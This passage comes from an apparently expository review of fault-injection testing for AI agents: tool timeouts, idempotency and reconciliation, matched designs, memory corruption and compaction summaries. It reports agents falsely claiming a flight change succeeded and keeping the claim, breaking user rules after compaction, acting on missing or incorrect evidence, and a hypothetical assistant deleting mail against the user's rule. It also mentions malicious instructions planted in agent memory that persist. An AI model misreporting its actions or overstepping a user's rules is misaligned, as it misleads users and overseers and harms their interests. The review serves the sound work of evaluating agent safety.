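The experiment covered 25 tasks, two open-weight models, three agent frameworks and three seeds. Each combination ran once without the fault injector, once with an idle injector that changed nothing, and once with faults, for 1,350 runs in all. A model judge scored how well each run completed its task, and unfinished runs got zero. The average score fell from 8.08 out of 10 with the idle injector to 3.23 with faults.

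Under faults, the 120-billion-parameter model kept no larger a share of its normal score than the 20-billion-parameter model. It also finished slightly fewer runs (91.1% against 95.6%), though chance could explain that gap. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit from size, and the comparison covers only one model family.

The drop in score is partly unavoidable because 91% of the fault mix consists of permanent faults, where the tool keeps failing however often the agent retries. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred were temporary or intermittent. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about the situation the mail assistant faced, where a server times out once and then recovers.

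### Messages and model replies that arrive damaged

Zhou and colleagues injected faults into messages between agents. They used 100 tasks, three model configurations and three ways of organising a team, and repeated each combination three times. Of 16,200 planned faults, 15,882 reached their target. The run failed in 80.2% of those cases.

Of the 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% produced no immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76.2% when a message arrived in a valid format but with some of its content missing, and zero when a message carrying evidence never arrived.

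Teams with a second path for evidence succeeded in 53.0% of faulted runs, compared with about 3% for the other two designs. This advantage depended on copying the evidence to the second path before the injector could alter it. When the fault occurred before the paths split, the advantage was less than one percentage point.

AgentChaos alters the replies an agent gets from its model, without changing the agent's code. It reports that in tests of five agent systems with four models, the share of tasks solved on a single attempt fell by up to 50 percentage points. Cut-off or empty replies did more damage than some more severe faults because they caused no error. They were also hard to diagnose afterwards, with an accuracy of 4.3% for cut-off replies.

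### A payment whose confirmation never arrives

Suppose an agent pays a $500 invoice and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The payment service may have charged the account, or the request may never have reached it. From the agent's side, these two cases look the same. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, describe three ways of acting without knowing which is true, and each can go wrong:

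| The agent's response | If the payment went through | If it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Pay again | The invoice is paid twice | The invoice is paid once |
| Assume success | Correct | The invoice stays unpaid |
| Request a refund | The money comes back | The agent gets a refund for money it never paid |

An *idempotency key* makes it safe to retry a payment. The harness gives the payment a unique ID before sending it and attaches the same ID to every retry. If the service receives an ID it has already processed, it doesn't charge the account again. This works only if the service stores the IDs and checks new requests against them.

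Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested how much an idempotency key achieves, using alerts, support tickets and case records instead of payments. Xu collected 96 model replies in advance and replayed the requested actions under ten kinds of fault, in 7,513 trials on Windows and another 7,513 on Linux. The target system kept its own record of every change, so Xu could compare what had happened with what the harness had recorded.

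A follow-up experiment covered the case in which the change succeeds but the reply arrives late or not at all. These are the results on Linux:

| Harness | Change made more than once | Outcome still unknown | Eventually successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three simpler versions without keys (each) | 66 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Keys and a log of intended actions | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
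| Keys, log and *reconciliation* | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

In reconciliation, the harness queries the target system after a fault to check whether the change happened. With the key alone, no action took effect twice, but the harness never determined whether the action had succeeded.

In the simpler versions, all 34 trials without a repeat involved moving a case from one state to another. The target first checked that the case was still in its old state, so it rejected the second request. Some of the repeats were also harmless, since updating a ticket a second time with the same text changes nothing, but a second alert or payment is more serious.

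The result in the middle row partly reflects how Xu built the harness. Without reconciliation, the harness reported an unfinished action as uncertain and did not send it again. Trofimov and Novikov list resending with the same key as another way to settle an unknown outcome, provided the service supports it. The follow-up reused 12 cases and involved no live model, so the perfect scores show only that the code handles these cases as designed.

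An agent with a reliable key could still make mistakes, because the key identifies only the request and not its purpose. If the model reacts to the missing confirmation by paying from a different account, the harness may treat this as a new payment and give it a new key. The model might also tell the user that the payment failed when it had gone through. To find out how often these mistakes happen, an evaluator would have to repeat Xu's fault injections with live models.

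The protection also slows the system down. The full version completed about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. It did not mark an action as finished unless it could save evidence of it, so 75 of 100 actions were left unresolved when Xu injected faults into the saving step.

A harness often can't determine from a tool's description whether a retry is safe. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools on public MCP servers and found that the protocol's standard labels are only rough hints. None of the labels fully expresses the information a harness needs, such as whether it can look up the outcome of an earlier request.

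### Whether the fault fired, arrived and mattered

A fault test provides little information about an agent if the fault never takes effect. In the MCP experiment, no fault fired in 55 of the 450 runs meant to include one. In some of these runs, the agent made no tool calls. One agent converted units from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. Excluding the 55 runs increases the measured drop in score from 60% to 67%.

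A triggered fault must also reach the model, which may not happen if the harness discards the bad result and retries. Zhou and colleagues checked whether faults got through by comparing each original message with the one delivered. The agent must then use the affected information. If the injector changes a return date that the task never needs, a correct result doesn't show that the agent noticed the error.

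*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as having ignored evidence only if the agent saw that evidence before it acted. In one test, a customer asks to change a flight. The injector blocks the change, but the tool still reports success. If the agent then tells the customer that the flight has changed, it may have ignored a contradiction, or it may have believed the only information it had.

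Agents made the false claim in 101 of 141 runs (72%). In 57 runs, the agent looked up the reservation and received the unchanged record in time to avoid the false claim, but it still made the claim in 17 of them (30%). In the other 84 runs, the agent hadn't checked in time, and it always made the false claim. It looked up the reservation afterwards in 27 of these runs and never looked in the remaining 57.

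Whether an agent checked depended heavily on the model. The gpt-5.6-luna configuration received the record in time in all 29 of its runs, while the deepseek-v4-pro configuration did so in none of its 30. When He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted agents to reread the reservation, false claims rose from 76 of 115 runs to all 115. A developer could therefore reduce this failure by making the harness read back every change, but that would not improve how the model weighs evidence.

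He and colleagues also distinguish preventing an error from correcting it later. Of the 27 agents that looked at the record only after making the false claim, 26 had dropped the claim by the end. Of the 17 that had the record beforehand, 14 still maintained the claim. An agent that admits its mistake may not have changed the flight, so an evaluator has to check the reservation itself.

Automated analysis of these trajectories was unreliable. In 45 of 88 runs, an adapted version of AgentRx, the labelling tool Microsoft described, found the exact step at which the agent first relied on the false information. It also reported such reliance in 16 of 30 faulted runs in which the agent never relied on the false information.

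### Matched runs with and without the fault

Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of its runs, and an evaluator compares 20 runs with an injected fault to 20 without one. If the fault has no effect, the two success rates will differ by 15 percentage points or more about one time in three. If the two groups also contain different tasks, the comparison is even less reliable.

In a matched design, every faulted run has a partner with the same task, model and settings but no fault. For a late fault, the evaluator can restore a snapshot taken just before the fault and start both groups from there, as with control branches. Matching removes differences between tasks, but the runs in a pair can still differ by chance, so the evaluator needs many pairs.

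The clean runs should pass through the same injector, switched on but changing nothing, which rules out the injector itself as the cause of the failures. Zhou and colleagues did this, as did Iannillo and colleagues. Paired clean runs can also help with diagnosis. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) reports that language models were poor at identifying injected faults from execution records, and that comparing against a reference run helped with some faults.

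Evaluators often keep only the tasks that the agent solved in a clean run, then count how many fail with the fault. This overstates the harm from the fault, because an agent that solves a task 80% of the time will fail 20% of its faulted runs even when the fault is harmless. One of the measures used by Zhou and colleagues has this weakness, although the bias can't explain losses of over 96% in their less robust teams. Evaluators can correct for the bias by running each selected task again without the fault and comparing the faulted runs with these reruns.

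The runs being compared also need similar exposure to faults. In the MCP experiment, runs in one framework encountered 8.6 faults on average and runs in another encountered 2.3, because the first framework made more tool calls. The first framework's lower scores may reflect worse error handling, more faults, or both.

### Corrupting memory early and measuring harm later

The mail assistant's deletion at step 62 resulted from a summary written at step 40. An evaluator can study such delayed effects by corrupting the agent's memory at one step and letting the run finish.

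*Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) describes an informal test of this kind. The researchers altered entries in an agent's working memory during runs that had otherwise succeeded on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions. When they changed the plan right after the agent had written it, the agent followed the false plan to the end. The agent often noticed, however, when they changed a fact several steps after it had established it, because the search results behind the fact were still in its history. The test produced no error rates, but it suggests that the same false note would be more dangerous after a compaction, which can remove the history the agent needs to catch it.

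*MemDoctor* (2026) uses a more careful design for agents that answer questions about long conversations. The researchers plant an error in memory, carry it through every later update, and have the agent answer the affected questions at the end. But any edit to memory changes the later prompts, which can change the answers by chance. So they repeat the process with an edit that only reorders the sentences, and attribute only the difference between the two runs to the error. An equivalent test of the mail assistant would reword a rule in one group and remove it in the other.

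The injected memory also has to fit the rest of the run. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), a user who preferred economy flights now prefers business class. To create an outdated memory, the researchers restore the old preference, remove the new one, and rewrite the step that made the update. Otherwise the history would contradict the memory, and the agent might notice the tampering rather than the error.

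Bad records don't necessarily lose their influence with time. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), harmful instructions planted in memory did not consistently weaken after up to five harmless tasks, though five tasks is a small number for an assistant that someone uses every day.

The evidence is strongest for **compaction summaries**. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gave agents a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, followed by a long stretch of ordinary work and then a request that would break the rule. The seven models tested never broke any of the nine rules when they could see the full history, but they broke them in 30% of runs after the history was compacted.

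Chen then edited a summary directly to isolate the cause. The model GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when it was removed from the summary, and in none when it was restored. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports the same pattern, with no unsafe outcomes in 100 runs whose summaries kept the rules. That comparison is less controlled because the other two groups came from the study's earlier experiments.

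The model that writes the summary can matter more than the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Evaluators should therefore test the summariser separately. Compaction raised violations of company policies by 50 percentage points, but it raised violations of rules against things that models tend to refuse anyway, such as revealing private data, by only six. The user's rule about deleting mail is closer to a company policy.

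Chen designed the scenarios to expose this fault, with very short summaries and a tempting request soon afterwards. Salle and colleagues looked at real coding sessions and found a weaker pattern. Agents broke 7 of 24 rules that a summary had dropped and 26 of 137 that it had kept, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.28). Another 24 dropped rules never became relevant again.

Faults can also occur in the model's own weights. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite an experiment that flipped two random bits in a model's weights in each of 4,300 agent runs. The agents often still finished the task, at a higher cost, but a few of the flips caused meaningful errors in otherwise normal behavior.

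### Failed tasks and unsafe actions

*ReliabilityBench*, AgentChaos and the MCP experiment mainly measure whether agents still complete their tasks. That can be a poor guide to safety. After the timeout, the mail assistant might do any of these:

| Response | Inbox tidy | User's rule kept |
|---|---|---|
| Try archiving again | Yes | Yes |
| Stop and tell the user | No | Yes |
| Delete the newsletters | Yes | No |

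A test that checked only for a tidy inbox would pass the agent that deleted messages and fail the one that stopped. Chen's experiment avoids this by checking each action against the rule. In one part of the study by Zhou and colleagues, every run with an injected fault completed its task, but an agent accepted incorrect evidence in 97.2% of them.

Missing information is especially important to test, because the safe response is often to do nothing. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested ten combinations of model and harness on tasks with serious consequences. When the evidence needed to justify an action was missing, agents sometimes acted anyway. They reacted more strongly when the requester contradicted the evidence than when the evidence was absent. A fault test for the mail assistant should therefore include a search for the user's approval that returns nothing, as well as one that returns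 a refusal.

Measuring only unsafe actions has the opposite weakness, because an agent that gives up after every timeout would get a perfect score. Evaluators can apply both checks to the same matched runs and report how often each fault leads to an unfinished task, an unsafe action, or both.
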